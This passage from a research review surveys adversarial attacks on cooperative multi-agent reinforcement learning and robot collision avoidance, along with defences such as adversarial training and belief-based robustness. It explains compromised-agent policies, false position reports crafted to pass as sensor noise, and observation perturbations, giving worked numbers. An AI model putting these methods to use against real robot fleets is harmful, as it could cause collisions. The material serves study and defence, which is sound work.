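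In these figures the attack acted at every step, so its advantage over random behaviour must come from the actions it chose rather than from its timing, which Liu and colleagues credit for its strength. Timing could matter when the attack acts less often. When the StarCraft agent misbehaved at a quarter of the steps, the team's win rate fell from 95.5% to 32% with the random attack, 18% with the white-box timed attack and 13.5% with the black-box timed attack. Keeping the networks secret therefore gave the team little protection.

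A team of three also does worse if one member simply stops contributing, but Liu and colleagues did not test a team with one agent removed. In the landmark task, the full team occupied 1.61 landmarks on average. A crude estimate for two unaffected agents is two-thirds of that, or about 1.07. Under constant white-box attack, the average fell to between 0.49 and 0.57, which suggests that the teammates did worse too. However, random behaviour (0.50) did about as much harm as the counterfactual attack (0.49). The counterfactual attack did clearly more harm only at lower attack rates. When it was applied at a quarter of the steps, the team occupied 1.01 landmarks, compared with 1.31 for random behaviour at the same rate.

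Replays give more direct evidence that the counterfactual attack misled the teammates. In one episode of the landmark task, the compromised agent left its landmark just before a teammate reached another. The teammate then stood between the two empty landmarks until the episode ended. In StarCraft, the compromised marine sometimes drew a teammate into attacking the enemy and then ran away.

### Influence and cooperation

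*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a stronger attack for the same situation. It starts from adversarial policies like those of Gleave and colleagues, which work against a single opponent, and identifies two problems with using them against a team.

One difficulty is called the influence problem. All the agents in a team affect one another, so when the attacker changes what one victim does, the others react to that victim as well as to the attacker. This makes it hard for the attacker to tell which of its actions caused the change.

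The other is the cooperation problem, which is that a team can often make up for one member's mistake. If a robot turns into the wrong aisle, its teammates may go round it and still finish on time. An attacker therefore needs to push several victims towards actions that fail together, even if none of those actions looks especially bad alone.

The method's name comes from minority influence, the social psychology term for a few people bringing the majority round to a position by holding firmly to it. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one agent but can't choose which. The attacker doesn't know the victims' networks or rewards and can't alter their observations. During training it sees the simulator's whole state and how well the attack is going, but afterwards it sees only its own agent's observations. Li and colleagues therefore call the attack black-box, although it still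 needs a simulator in which the victims' policies run.

### Measuring influence in one direction

To solve the influence problem, the attacker needs a measure of how strongly its actions affect each victim. Researchers who train cooperative agents often use mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Let a be the attacker's action, v the victim's next action, s the current state, and u the victims' current actions. The mutual information between a and v is then

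I(a; v | s, u) = H(v | s, u) − H(v | s, u, a).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit when two actions are equally likely and zero when the victim is certain to take one of them. The first term is the uncertainty about the victim's next action when the attacker's action is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the attacker's action is known.

An attacker that maximises this quantity has to make the second term small, so its own action should make the victim's next action easy to predict. The victims' policies are fixed and hard to shift, but the attacker can change its own behaviour freely, so the easiest solution is for it to fit in with what the victims were going to do anyway. Li and colleagues call this part majority influence, because the majority shapes the minority's behaviour, and they leave it out. They keep H(v | s, u), which they call minority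 influence.

A small example shows why the full measure fails. Suppose a teammate always turns left, as it normally would, after the attacker makes move X, but turns left or right with equal probability after move Y. An attacker that always chooses Y causes the most confusion, and H(v | s, u) is 1 bit. But H(v | s, u, a) is also 1 bit, because knowing that the attacker chose Y doesn't help predict the turn. The mutual information is therefore 0, the same as if the attacker had always chosen the harmless X. An attacker that chooses X and Y equally often scores about 0.31 bits, although it causes less confusion. Without the conforming part, always choosing Y scores 1 bit.

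Li and colleagues confirmed that the omitted part weakened the attack. When they put it back, the attack on one simulated running robot did worse than an ordinary adversarial policy with no measure of influence. Mutual information alone also often did worse than the ordinary policy, and giving it more weight worsened the results further.

### A harmful target for each victim

Maximising entropy makes victims act unpredictably, but a team may withstand that, so the method also needs a way to solve the cooperation problem. The entropy of the victim's action equals a constant minus a KL divergence, which measures how far the victim's action probabilities are from uniform. Maximising entropy therefore pushes the victim towards choosing all actions with equal probability. Li and colleagues replaced this uniform target with a specific action for each victim.

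A second learning agent, the targeted adversarial oracle, chooses these actions. It sees the whole state, picks a target action for every victim, and earns the same task reward as the attacker. By trial and error, it finds combinations of actions that make the team fail. The attacker then learns from the reward

r + λ Σᵢ d(pᵢ, targetᵢ),

where r is the attacker's task reward and λ sets the weight given to influence. A separate network predicts each victim's next action, and pᵢ is its prediction averaged over the attacker's possible moves. With a fixed set of actions, d is minus the sum of the differences between the predicted probabilities and the target.

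Suppose a victim will go forward with probability 0.7, left with 0.2 and right with 0.1, and the target is right. The differences are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, so d is −1.8. If the attacker moves in a way that changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, d rises to −0.8. With λ = 0.1, the increase adds 0.1 to the attacker's reward at that step.

The oracle learns together with the attacker, so it can adapt to how much influence the attacker has. In a StarCraft battle, it chose definite targets for two victims that reacted strongly to the attacker. It varied its targets more for a third victim that reacted less, which at least tended to keep that victim from taking its best action. After training, the attacker acts without the oracle.

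### Results in simulation

Li and colleagues compared the new attack with four others in twelve simulated tasks. Six were StarCraft battles. In the other six, several agents each controlled some of the joints of one body and had to make it run fast. The new attack did the most damage in ten of the twelve tasks.

At the start of a battle of ten marines against eleven, the compromised marine drew some of its teammates to one side. This split the team, and the group that arrived first faced the whole enemy force alone. Each marine was still moving or shooting, but they stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time. The oracle had encouraged both mistakes by setting targets that sent some victims north and others east and gave them different enemies to shoot at.

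The tasks with a single simulated body are less relevant to robot teams. In those tasks, a compromised agent controls a joint, so it physically drags the rest of the body along and doesn't need to mislead the other agents.

### Ten robots in a room

The physical test used ten e-puck2s, small wheeled robots common in laboratories, in an indoor arena. The robots started at scattered positions and had to gather in one place. Their policies and the attacker's were learned in a simulator and stayed fixed during the test. The attacker's reward rose with the distances between the robots. The researchers ran each attack ten times.

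On average, Adversarial Minority Influence scored 5.43 points more than the best of the other attacks, and its advantage over each of them was statistically significant. Under the other attacks, the compromised robot drove away while the nine victims gathered as usual. Under Adversarial Minority Influence, one victim joined the compromised robot instead of the main group.

The researchers' score counted the compromised robot's own distance from the others, so an attacker could raise the score just by driving away. The best evidence that the attack misled any other robot is therefore the one victim that followed the compromised robot in the photographed run. The other eight victims gathered normally, so the effect in that run was limited.

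Li and colleagues call this the first successful attack on a real-world robot swarm. Wu, Ye and colleagues also tested their message attack on physical robots in 2023, so the claim depends partly on what counts as a swarm. Li and colleagues make the narrower claim that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first real-world test of an adversarial policy. Gathering in an open arena is easier than path finding, because the robots share one goal and have no narrow passages to negotiate.

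### Attacking the agents that come to help

A team trained to handle disruptions may learn to help a member that starts behaving badly. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that exploits this response. It forces one agent into a harmful action, then attacks the teammates most likely to help.

The attack directly replaces the chosen agents' actions. The attacker must be able to override any agent and needs the team's joint value function, the network that estimates how good a combination of actions is for the whole team. This is far more access than Li and colleagues assumed. The team also has several compromised members for a few steps.

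The attacker first picks one agent at random and replaces its action with the one that gives the lowest joint estimate, Q. The loss is ΔQ = Q(s, a) − Q(s, ã), where a is the team's original joint action and ã is the altered one. The attacker then calculates how one training step aimed at reducing this loss would change the other agents' ratings of their own actions. The agents whose ratings would change most are the likely helpers, and the attacker overrides their actions for the next few steps (three in the main experiments).

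Suppose the altered action lowers Q from 10 to 7. Two teammates each have two possible actions, which they currently choose with equal probability. After the imagined training step, the first would choose them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the second with 0.55 and 0.45. The KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is about 0.22 for the first and 0.005 for the second, so the attacker targets the first.

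The attacker also uses a prediction network to decide when to start. The network estimates, for each of the next 20 steps, how much Q would fall if the attack began then, and the attacker is more likely to attack when the expected fall is greatest.

Across six StarCraft maps, ordinary QMIX teams won 98.7% of their battles without an attack, 69.6% under an older attack method, and 39.4% under the Wolfpack attack. The older method combines many attackers that each target one agent at a time, so some of the difference between the two attacks may come from Wolfpack overriding several agents at once. But choosing the follow-up agents and time steps at random weakened the Wolfpack attack on both maps where this was tested. Picking the teammates nearest to the first victim was also less effective than Wolfpack's own way of choosing them.

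The result depended heavily on the map. Ordinary teams won 11.4% of battles with eight marines on each side and 31.0% with three. On another map, where three units of a different kind fought three enemies, they won 84.4%, so team size does not explain the difference.

### Cutting a team in two

In May 2026, many of the same researchers introduced an attack that targets the connections between agents instead of the team's estimated value (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The attack divides the team into two groups and tries to stop the groups from affecting each other.

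Mutual information is again the measure, but this attacker wants it to be small. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two groups' actions, o₁ what group 1 observes at the next step, and h the history so far. The influence of group 2 on group 1 then has two parts:

I(o₁, a₁; a₂ | h) = I(o₁; a₂ | a₁, h) + I(a₁; a₂ | h).

The first part is high when group 1 can see what group 2 does. To reduce it, the attacker finds the entries in each robot's observation that depend most on the other group's actions and sets them to zero. In a test with eight marines, these were the entries that showed the other group's marines, so zeroing them made those marines invisible.

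The second part is high when the two groups coordinate their actions. The attacker reduces it by sometimes replacing group 1's actions with those that reveal least about what group 2 is doing. In the marine battle, the chosen units retreated while the others attacked. In another battle, the attack drove away the aircraft that heals damaged units.

The attack needs control over both observations and actions, which few real attackers would have. It is mainly useful for training, since developers have that control in their own simulator. The method randomly splits the team into two groups at the start of each training episode, so the team practises with many different parts of its coordination missing. It attacks actions more often once the team is winning often enough.

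The researchers also tested the trained teams with one or two units disabled, which is more like a breakdown than an attack. Most teams trained by other methods did much worse with a unit missing, which shows that losing a member can be serious even if nobody is trying to deceive the rest. The 2022 study lacked this kind of comparison. With one unit disabled, teams with interaction-breaking training won 88.4% of battles on the eight-marine map and 88.7% on the map with the healing aircraft.

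Removing information completely during training worked better than distorting it. Adding random noise to the same observation entries instead of masking them lowered the win rates with a disabled unit to 78.1% and 71.9%. The trained units also learned to compensate for a missing partner. If a marine was in danger, a healthier one moved forward to take its place, and damaged units went to find the healing aircraft when it no longer came to them.

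### Training against one attacker and facing another

In the earlier humanoid experiments, training against one adversarial policy gave little protection against a new one. The StarCraft results are more mixed. In the Wolfpack study, Lee and colleagues trained a team against their own attack, a method called WALL, and compared it with teams trained in other ways. The table gives average win rates over the six maps, in per cent. ROMANCE trains a team against the older collection of single-agent attackers.

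| Training | No attack | Random attack | Single-agent attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Against random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL did better against random attacks than the team that had trained on them, and better than ROMANCE against the single-agent attackers. ROMANCE teams won 87.5% of battles against the attackers they had practised with but only 59.1% against the Wolfpack attack. In these tests, training against the stronger attack also protected teams against the weaker ones, and it did not reduce their performance when there was no attack.

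A year later, WALL had the same problem as ROMANCE. Lee and colleagues report that its performance dropped sharply under the interaction-breaking attack. Teams trained against that attack did better than teams trained with earlier methods across the attacks tested, including random changes, attacks on observations and the Wolfpack attack. The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because it trains teams with parts of their observations missing, whereas WALL trains them only against altered actions.

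In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, another group (Chen, Wang and colleagues) tested ROMANCE against Adversarial Minority Influence, which they compared with their own attack. The table shows win rates in per cent for ordinary QMIX teams and ROMANCE teams in StarCraft and a football simulator.

| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | ROMANCE, no attack | ROMANCE, attacked |
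|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 units | 100 | 25 | 94 | 22 |
| StarCraft, 9 units | 100 | 17 | 91 | 19 |
| StarCraft, 24 units | 100 | 36 | 90 | 33 |
| StarCraft, 27 units | 94 | 39 | 84 | 37 |
| Football, counter-attack | 100 | 5 | 91 | 6 |
| Football, three against one | 100 | 16 | 98 | 16 |

ROMANCE's teams did worse than the ordinary teams when nobody was attacking, and under attack their win rates were within three percentage points of the ordinary teams' on every task. ROMANCE probably helped so little under attack because it prepares a team for brief interference with one agent at a time, while Adversarial Minority Influence controls the same agent for the whole episode and plans ahead. Chen and colleagues had no particular reason to tune a rival attack, so an attacker who did tune it might do more damage than the table shows.

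The results for the larger teams also suggest that team size alone gives limited protection. One compromised unit out of 27 reduced an ordinary team's win rate from 94% to 39%. But that team was fighting 30 enemies, so it had little room for error. A warehouse fleet with spare time in its schedule might cope better.

The main comparisons for WALL and interaction-breaking training do not include an agent that works against its team throughout an episode, so it is unknown whether either method would withstand Adversarial Minority Influence. All of these defences were developed and tested in games. Li and colleagues did not try to defend their ten physical robots, so there is no evidence yet that adversarial training helps a real robot team with a compromised member.

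### When any teammate may be disloyal

Adversarial training usually produces one strategy for every situation. A team trained to always expect a compromised teammate may stop relying on its members even when none of them is compromised. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), by much of the group behind Adversarial Minority Influence, each agent instead keeps updating its estimate of whether the others are compromised. In computer science, a Byzantine failure is one in which a component may do anything, whether through a fault or an attack.

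The method gives every agent a type that is hidden from its teammates. Agent i carries out the action its own policy chooses if its type θᵢ is 0, and an action chosen by an adversary if θᵢ is 1. Each agent estimates its teammates' types from what it has observed so far. Its policy uses these estimates, so it can cooperate closely with teammates that appear loyal and rely less on one that doesn't. During training, the adversary learns to do as much harm as possible, so the agents practise against deliberate attacks as well as faults.

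Bayes' rule describes how such an opinion should change. Suppose a robot starts with a 10% suspicion that a teammate is compromised. The teammate then stops in a doorway, which a loyal robot would do 5% of the time and a compromised one 50% of the time. The suspicion rises to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 53%. A second, equally suspicious act raises it to about 92%. In the actual method, a neural network learns to make these estimates, because nobody can list the probabilities in advance.

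The researchers prove that an equilibrium exists in which each agent's policy is the best it can do, given its current beliefs, against the worst adversary. They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the resulting policy does at least as well as earlier approaches that don't update their beliefs. This guarantees little in the first few steps, when the agents have seen almost nothing and a wrong move in a narrow passage could already block the team. The experiments used a simple matrix game, a food-gathering game and StarCraft, with no physical robots.

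A careful attacker could also avoid suspicious behaviour. If a compromised robot only does things that a loyal one is equally likely to do, Bayes' rule leaves the suspicion at 10%. This would limit the harm it could do, but perhaps not by much in a crowded aisle, where loyal robots often stop and turn back.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how visible an attack is. They applied an existing detector, which predicts each agent's probable actions and flags unlikely ones, to teams under several attacks. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of abnormal actions that were caught, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Against Adversarial Minority Influence, the detector scored between 0.65 and 0.81, scoring lowest on the two largest StarCraft teams. The attack is therefore far from invisible, but an operator who relied on this detector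 would still face false alarms or missed attacks.

Liu and colleagues warn against simply expelling any agent that behaves oddly, because it may only have a poor view of its surroundings. They recommend checking agents' short-term behaviour while the team is running, to keep them out of dangerous states whether the cause is an attack or a fault. Expulsion would also be less useful on a warehouse floor than in a radio network, since the other robots would still have to get past the expelled machine.

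## False position reports in collision avoidance, 2018 to 2025

A compromised robot can also mislead its teammates without moving, by reporting a false position. In a centrally planned fleet, a hijacked robot falsified its position to hide a detour from the controller. When a team has no controller, the robots steer by each other's reported positions, so a false report can directly change how the others move.

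*Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Long and colleagues, 2018) describes two common ways for robots to learn where their neighbours are. Some teams rely on an external system that tracks every robot, and others broadcast their positions and velocities by radio. An attacker who breaks into either can report a false position for a robot, and so may not need to hijack the robot itself.

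### Choosing a safe velocity

In decentralised collision avoidance, each robot repeatedly picks a velocity based on the positions and velocities of its neighbours. Many methods begin with the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if no robot changed course. Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, trace the idea to Fiorini and Shiller. They explain that its main weakness is oscillation, in which two robots swerve to avoid each other, then turn back onto a collision course once the way is clear. Later methods therefore divide the work of avoiding the collision between the two robots.

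The best known of these is Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), by van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha. Let p be the neighbour's position relative to the robot, R the sum of their radii, and τ the time horizon, meaning how far ahead the robot looks. The dangerous relative velocities are

VO = { v : |tv − p| < R for some t between 0 and τ }.

On a diagram of velocities, this set is a cone that opens towards the neighbour, with its tip cut off. The missing tip contains velocities too slow to cause a collision within the horizon.

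If the current relative velocity is inside the set, ORCA finds u, the smallest change that takes it to the edge. The robot makes half of this change and expects the neighbour to make the other half. Its new velocity v′ must satisfy

(v′ − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0,

where v_A is its current velocity and n is the direction that leads straight out of the set. This rules out everything on one side of a line. Each neighbour adds a line of its own, and the robot takes the permitted velocity closest to the one it would prefer, usually straight towards its goal.

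The two halves add up to u, so the robots avoid each other without exchanging plans, but they must calculate from the same facts. Fan and colleagues note that ORCA assumes perfect knowledge of the surrounding robots' positions, velocities and shapes.

### A neighbour in the wrong place

Suppose a robot at the origin moves east at 1 m/s, and R is 1 m. A neighbour stands still at (4.0 m, 1.2 m). The robot will pass 1.2 m south of the neighbour, which is more than R, so it can keep its velocity.

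Now a false report puts the neighbour at (4.0, 0.8). The robot appears to be heading for a collision in 3.4 seconds, within a horizon of 5 seconds. The tangent formulas in *Forecast-Driven MPC for Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance* (Hailu, Gebregziabher and Raj, 2025), used there for a related planner, give the size of the correction. The neighbour seems to lie arctan(0.8/4.0) = 11.3° north of the robot's course. The cone extends arcsin(R/|p|) = 14.2° on either side of that direction, so its southern edge is 2.9° south of the robot's course. At 1 m/s, the smallest velocity change that reaches this edge is sin 2.9°, or about 0.050 m/s, almost directly sideways. The robot's half of this change is 0.025 m/s.

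A single false report moves the robot 2.5 mm off its line if the robot updates its velocity ten times a second and the next report is true. If the false report continues, the robot keeps adding half of the remaining correction and passes about 0.2 m further south than it needed to. On an open floor, this does almost no harm, and the robot has moved away from the real neighbour.

The same kind of error has different effects elsewhere. The table gives the response to a stationary neighbour reported at four positions.

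| Reported position (m) | Predicted contact | Change needed (m/s) | Robot's half (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.0, 1.2) | none | 0 | 0 |
| (4.0, 0.8) | 3.4 s | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| (1.5, 0.8) | 0.9 s | 0.139 | 0.069 |
| (4.0, 0.05) | 3.0 s | 0.238 | 0.119 |

A robot needs a larger correction to avoid a nearby neighbour because there is less time to make it. In a crowd, even a small correction can matter because the lines from other neighbours may leave the robot few velocities to choose from.

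A false report can also hide an impending collision. If the neighbour is at (4.0, 0.8) but is reported at (4.0, 1.2), ORCA does not change the robot's velocity. After three seconds of such reports, the collision is 0.4 seconds away, and the velocity change needed to avoid it has grown from 0.05 to 0.22 m/s. The neighbour may still be able to avoid the collision if it has accurate information and room to move aside.

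The most sensitive case is a head-on meeting, because a small position error can change which way the robot turns. Suppose the neighbour is at (4.0, 0.05) and drives west at 1 m/s. With accurate positions, the robot turns south at about 0.23 m/s and the neighbour turns north at the same speed, so they pass each other. If the robot instead receives a report that places the neighbour at (4.0, −0.05), it turns north. The neighbour, which has accurate positions, also turns north, so they remain on a collision course even though both followed the rule.

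The error here is only 10 cm. If the next report is true, the robots have lost 0.1 of the 1.5 seconds before contact and can probably recover. They may not recover if they are much closer when the false report arrives, or if the false reports continue.

### Learned controllers

*GLAS* shows how a learned controller can depend on the same information. Rivière, Hönig and colleagues (2020), in *GLAS*, trained a network to imitate a central planner using only what each robot can observe nearby. They made about 200,000 demonstrations on maps of 8 by 8 metres, with up to 16 robots. The controller combines the network's action π with a safety action b:

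action = απ + (1 − α)b.

The safety action pushes the robot away from anything too close. The weight α stays near 1 while the robot has enough space and can fall to 0 when it is in danger. The controller measures this space as h = (d − r)/(s − r) for each neighbour or obstacle, where d is the distance from the robot's centre to the nearest point of that neighbour or obstacle, r is the robot's radius and s is its sensing range. A collision makes h negative. Rivière and colleagues proved that the combined controller keeps the robots from colliding if they start far enough apart and fit within their assumed radius.

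In simulations with 2 to 16 robots, GLAS had a success rate 20% higher than ORCA's. A version that kept the safety action but replaced the network with a simple pull towards the goal did about as well as ORCA, so the improvement came from the network. The researchers also flew up to 12 small Crazyflie quadrotors, tracked by a motion capture system.

Both parts of the controller use the same relative positions, so the safety action is not an independent check on the network. Suppose r is 0.2 m, s is 2.2 m, and the safety action takes effect when h falls below 0.15. A neighbour 0.4 m away gives h = 0.1 and triggers it. A false report that places the neighbour 0.2 m further away raises h to 0.2, which leaves the network in almost full control. The network receives the same false position, so it is also less likely to turn away.

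In the 2018 policy by Fan and colleagues, each robot's network receives its last three laser scans, the direction and distance to its goal, and its own velocity. Each scan covers 180 degrees with 512 distance readings and reaches 4 metres. The network receives no position reports from other robots and detects them only through the scans, so an attacker cannot use a false report to change where a robot appears to be.

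Each of the researchers' physical robots used a radio positioning system, accurate to about 15 cm, only to locate its goal. An attacker who falsified this position data could send a robot to the wrong place, but the robot would still avoid whatever its laser detected on the way.

This independence did not make the policy perform worse. In one test, 20 simulated robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. All of them arrived when the researchers combined the learned policy with a few simple control rules for open space and emergencies. With a version of ORCA adapted to wheeled robots, 78% arrived, even though that version had the true positions and velocities of all the robots. But the learned policy had no safety proof, and it collided more often in the real world than in simulation.

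In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for Crazyflie drones that broadcast their positions and velocities 50 times a second. Each drone uses only the two nearest positions it receives, so a false report of a nearby drone could push a real neighbour out of the policy's input. The drones carry range sensors, but the training simulator did not model how other drones appear to those sensors. In flight, when another drone is in a sensor's view, the sensor's reading is set to its maximum of 2 metres, so that reading cannot be used to check position reports.

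Chiu and colleagues found that about as many drones reached their goals without a collision when position reports arrived five times a second instead of 50. At their usual speed of half a metre per second, drones travel only about 10 cm between reports at the lower rate. The resulting position errors always lie along the drone's path, whereas an attacker can choose an error in the most harmful direction, so tolerance of delay is weak evidence of tolerance to attack.

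### Raven's search for harmful reports

Because the robots in a team all react to each other, it is difficult to find the right moment and direction for a false position report by hand. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2025) presents Raven, a tool that automatically searches for false data that would have a specific effect on the team, such as herding the robots.

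Raven describes these effects in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "at some point in the next 20 seconds, these two robots come within 1 metre of each other". Tools of this kind can usually score how close a run came to making such a statement true. A run with a closest approach of 1.3 metres is a better starting point than one with a closest approach of 1.6 metres. A stochastic optimiser then tries random variations and concentrates on the promising ones. Raven also tries to minimise the positional displacement and the number of false reports.

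To pass as sensor noise, each false value must stay within the sensor's normal error range, and the values must be consistent enough in space and time to describe a believable movement. These conditions rule out many crude attacks. The 40 cm error in the first example above is far larger than the 15 cm error of Fan and colleagues' positioning system. If it appeared between two reports a tenth of a second apart, the stationary neighbour would also seem to have moved at 4 m/s. The 10 cm error in the head-on example would be much harder to tell from noise.

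Yeke and colleagues tested Raven against ORCA and GLAS in a numerical simulator, in a high-fidelity simulator and on Crazyflie drones. They report that a single false data injection can push robots off course or make them collide. They also identify five design flaws in the two algorithms and propose countermeasures.

The collisions are the more serious result, because "off course" could include a shift of a few millimetres. They are consistent with the small effect in the first worked example, where the robot had plenty of room and more than three seconds to recover. An attacker with a search tool can wait for a moment when the robots have little room and little time to recover.

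### Noise is a weaker test

Robot designers have long known that measured positions are inexact. *Chance constraint based multi agent navigation under uncertainty* (2016) notes that most multi-robot navigation algorithms still assume perfect estimates of the neighbours' states, and proposes a method that allows for errors. *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (2022) models each position with a bell-shaped probability distribution and keeps the probability of a collision below a chosen limit.

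A limit based on an assumed error distribution holds only if the errors follow that distribution. If random errors are typically 10 cm and independent, they partly cancel out, and the average of ten is typically about 3 cm. An attacker can instead report the same 10 cm error ten times, in whichever direction does the most harm. Each report looks normal, but the errors don't cancel out and their average stays at 10 cm.

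A designer could instead prepare for the worst error within a fixed bound. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) describes this option as enlarging the space around each robot, and warns that it can make robots overcautious. In the worked example, protection against errors of up to 40 cm would raise R from 1 to 1.4 m. The robot would then swerve to avoid the honest neighbour at (4.0, 1.2), which it could have passed safely. In a narrow aisle, two robots might no longer be able to pass each other. Smaller bounds require less extra space, so accurate sensors help by limiting the errors an attacker can introduce undetected.

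### Is a hand-designed rule safer?

Shen and colleagues credit classical methods with interpretable rules and explicit safety mechanisms, and list limited safety guarantees as a weakness of policies learned directly from observations. This view is common, and Raven's results narrow it but do not refute it. Yeke and colleagues found attacks on both ORCA, which is entirely hand-designed, and GLAS, which has a hand-designed safety action with a proof. The proofs establish that the robots will not collide if the positions are correct. A false report violates that condition, so the guarantee no longer applies even though the proof is still valid.

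Raven's results also cannot show whether hand-designed or learned controllers are safer in general, because GLAS combines the two and Raven's tests did not include a purely learned policy like the one by Fan and colleagues. That policy has no proof of safety, but false reports about neighbours cannot affect it because it detects them with its own laser. For this attack, the source of the position data matters more than whether the controller was hand-designed or learned. The learned policy may do worse against other attacks. An outsider can still mislead it by moving in front of the laser, and an attacker with access to the robot's software could alter the scan.

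A hand-designed rule is easier to analyze and fix than a neural network. An engineer can work out from ORCA's geometry that a 10 cm position error matters when two robots meet head-on, and can change the rule, for example by making every robot pass on the right when the positions are nearly symmetrical. With a neural network, the engineer would have to search for such cases and then retrain. But an attacker can also use ORCA's geometry to find these cases, without first having to steal a network's parameters or train a copy of it.

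Hand-designed safety rules may be more promising when they use information that the attacker does not control. In GLAS, for example, the safety action could use distances from an onboard laser while the network still used reported positions. A false report could still send a robot the wrong way, but the laser would trigger the safety action before the robot hit a neighbour in view. Wardega and colleagues' defence for centrally planned fleets used the same principle by checking robots' reports against what their teammates saw.

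## Altered observations in learned path finding, 2020 to 2026

An attacker who gets into the software between a robot's sensors and its policy can change anything the policy receives, including the laser scans that protected Fan and colleagues' robots against false position reports. Such an observation attack changes only the numbers entering the network, not the robots or the floor. Most research on observation attacks against teams has used computer games, especially StarCraft. In May 2026, Ahmed tested such attacks on learned path finding with four robots on a small grid.

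### Finding the action that hurts the team

Many attacks on single agents only make the network choose an action other than its usual one, which may do a team little harm. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the attack into two steps. The attacker first learns which action by one agent would hurt the team most, then alters that agent's observation until its network chooses that action.

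The target was a team of five StarCraft units trained with QMIX. The attacker could alter only one unit's observations, each a list of 96 numbers between −1 and 1.

In the first step, which is black-box, the attacker keeps the other four units' policies fixed and trains a network to choose actions for the victim that lower the team's reward. Lin and colleagues measured the harm from each way of choosing actions by letting the attacker control the victim directly for 500 games.

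| How the attacker chose the victim's actions | Team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action the victim rated worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| By the learned network | 9.39 | 0% |

A victim that acted at random already cost the team nearly every game. This team apparently could not spare a member, so the learned actions had little left to add. (The paper's abstract gives the undisturbed win rate as 98.9% instead of 99.8%.)

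The second step is white-box. The attacker uses the network's gradients, which show how each action's rating would change if an input number rose slightly. Changing one number was rarely enough, because changing a number such as the victim's health tends to raise or lower the ratings of all actions together. Lin and colleagues therefore changed two at a time. Suppose raising one number increases the target action's rating by 0.5 and a rival's by 0.3, while raising another lowers the target's rating by 0.1 and the rival's by 0.6. Raising both increases the target's rating by 0.4 and lowers the rival's by 0.3. The attacker changes the most effective pairs until the victim chooses the target action, and tries again with larger changes if that fails.

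Some target actions were hard to induce because the victim rated them far below its top-rated action. The strongest version of the attack therefore penalized the first network for choosing such actions. Under this version, the team won no games and its reward fell by 10.62, almost as much as the 10.65 lost when the attacker controlled the victim outright. The changes to the 96 numbers added up to 8.3 on average. A one-step gradient attack that did not aim for a particular action left the team winning 28.7% of its games, many more than when the victim acted at random.

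The misled unit left its team at the start of the battle and hid until its teammates were almost defeated. Occasionally, some of them followed it.

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared QMIX with MAPPO, another algorithm that uses central information only during training. Under attacks on observations, QMIX teams won 9.4% of games on one StarCraft map and none on another, while MAPPO teams were somewhat more robust. Because the agents' networks had the same structure, the researchers suspected that the central network used in training caused the difference. *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) adapted four single-agent defences for QMIX teams.

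### Attacks with less access

Chen and colleagues train a copy of each agent from records of what it observed and did, as Wu and colleagues do in their attack on messages. At every step, a second network chooses which agent to mislead and which action to induce. The attacker then uses the copy's gradients to find a small change to the agent's observation that should make the real agent take that action.

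The table gives the percentage of StarCraft games that ordinary QMIX teams won when each attack acted at every step. The second column of results comes from Chen and colleagues' own test of Lin and colleagues' method.

| Team size | No attack | One fixed victim (Lin and colleagues) | One victim chosen at each step | Random changes to every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 32 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
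| 24 | 100 | 43 | 22 | 16 |
| 27 | 94 | 47 | 28 | 23 |

Choosing a new agent to mislead at each step did much more damage than misleading the same one throughout. Random changes to every agent's observations did slightly more damage in the two larger teams, but they were two to three times as large. On these maps, the largest change to any number in an observation was 0.12 to 0.19 for the new attack and 0.33 to 0.39 for the random one.

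Chen and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box because the attacker never sees the agents' networks. While preparing the attack, however, the attacker can control the victims' actions and learn from the team's reward, which an outsider could hardly do with a working fleet.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker with much less access, who can only read and slightly alter the team's observations and cannot see its actions, rewards or networks. Robots cooperate well when they have a consistent picture of their surroundings, and the attack disrupts that consistency. For example, if two robots have to surround a target together, the attacker can make each one see it in a different place.

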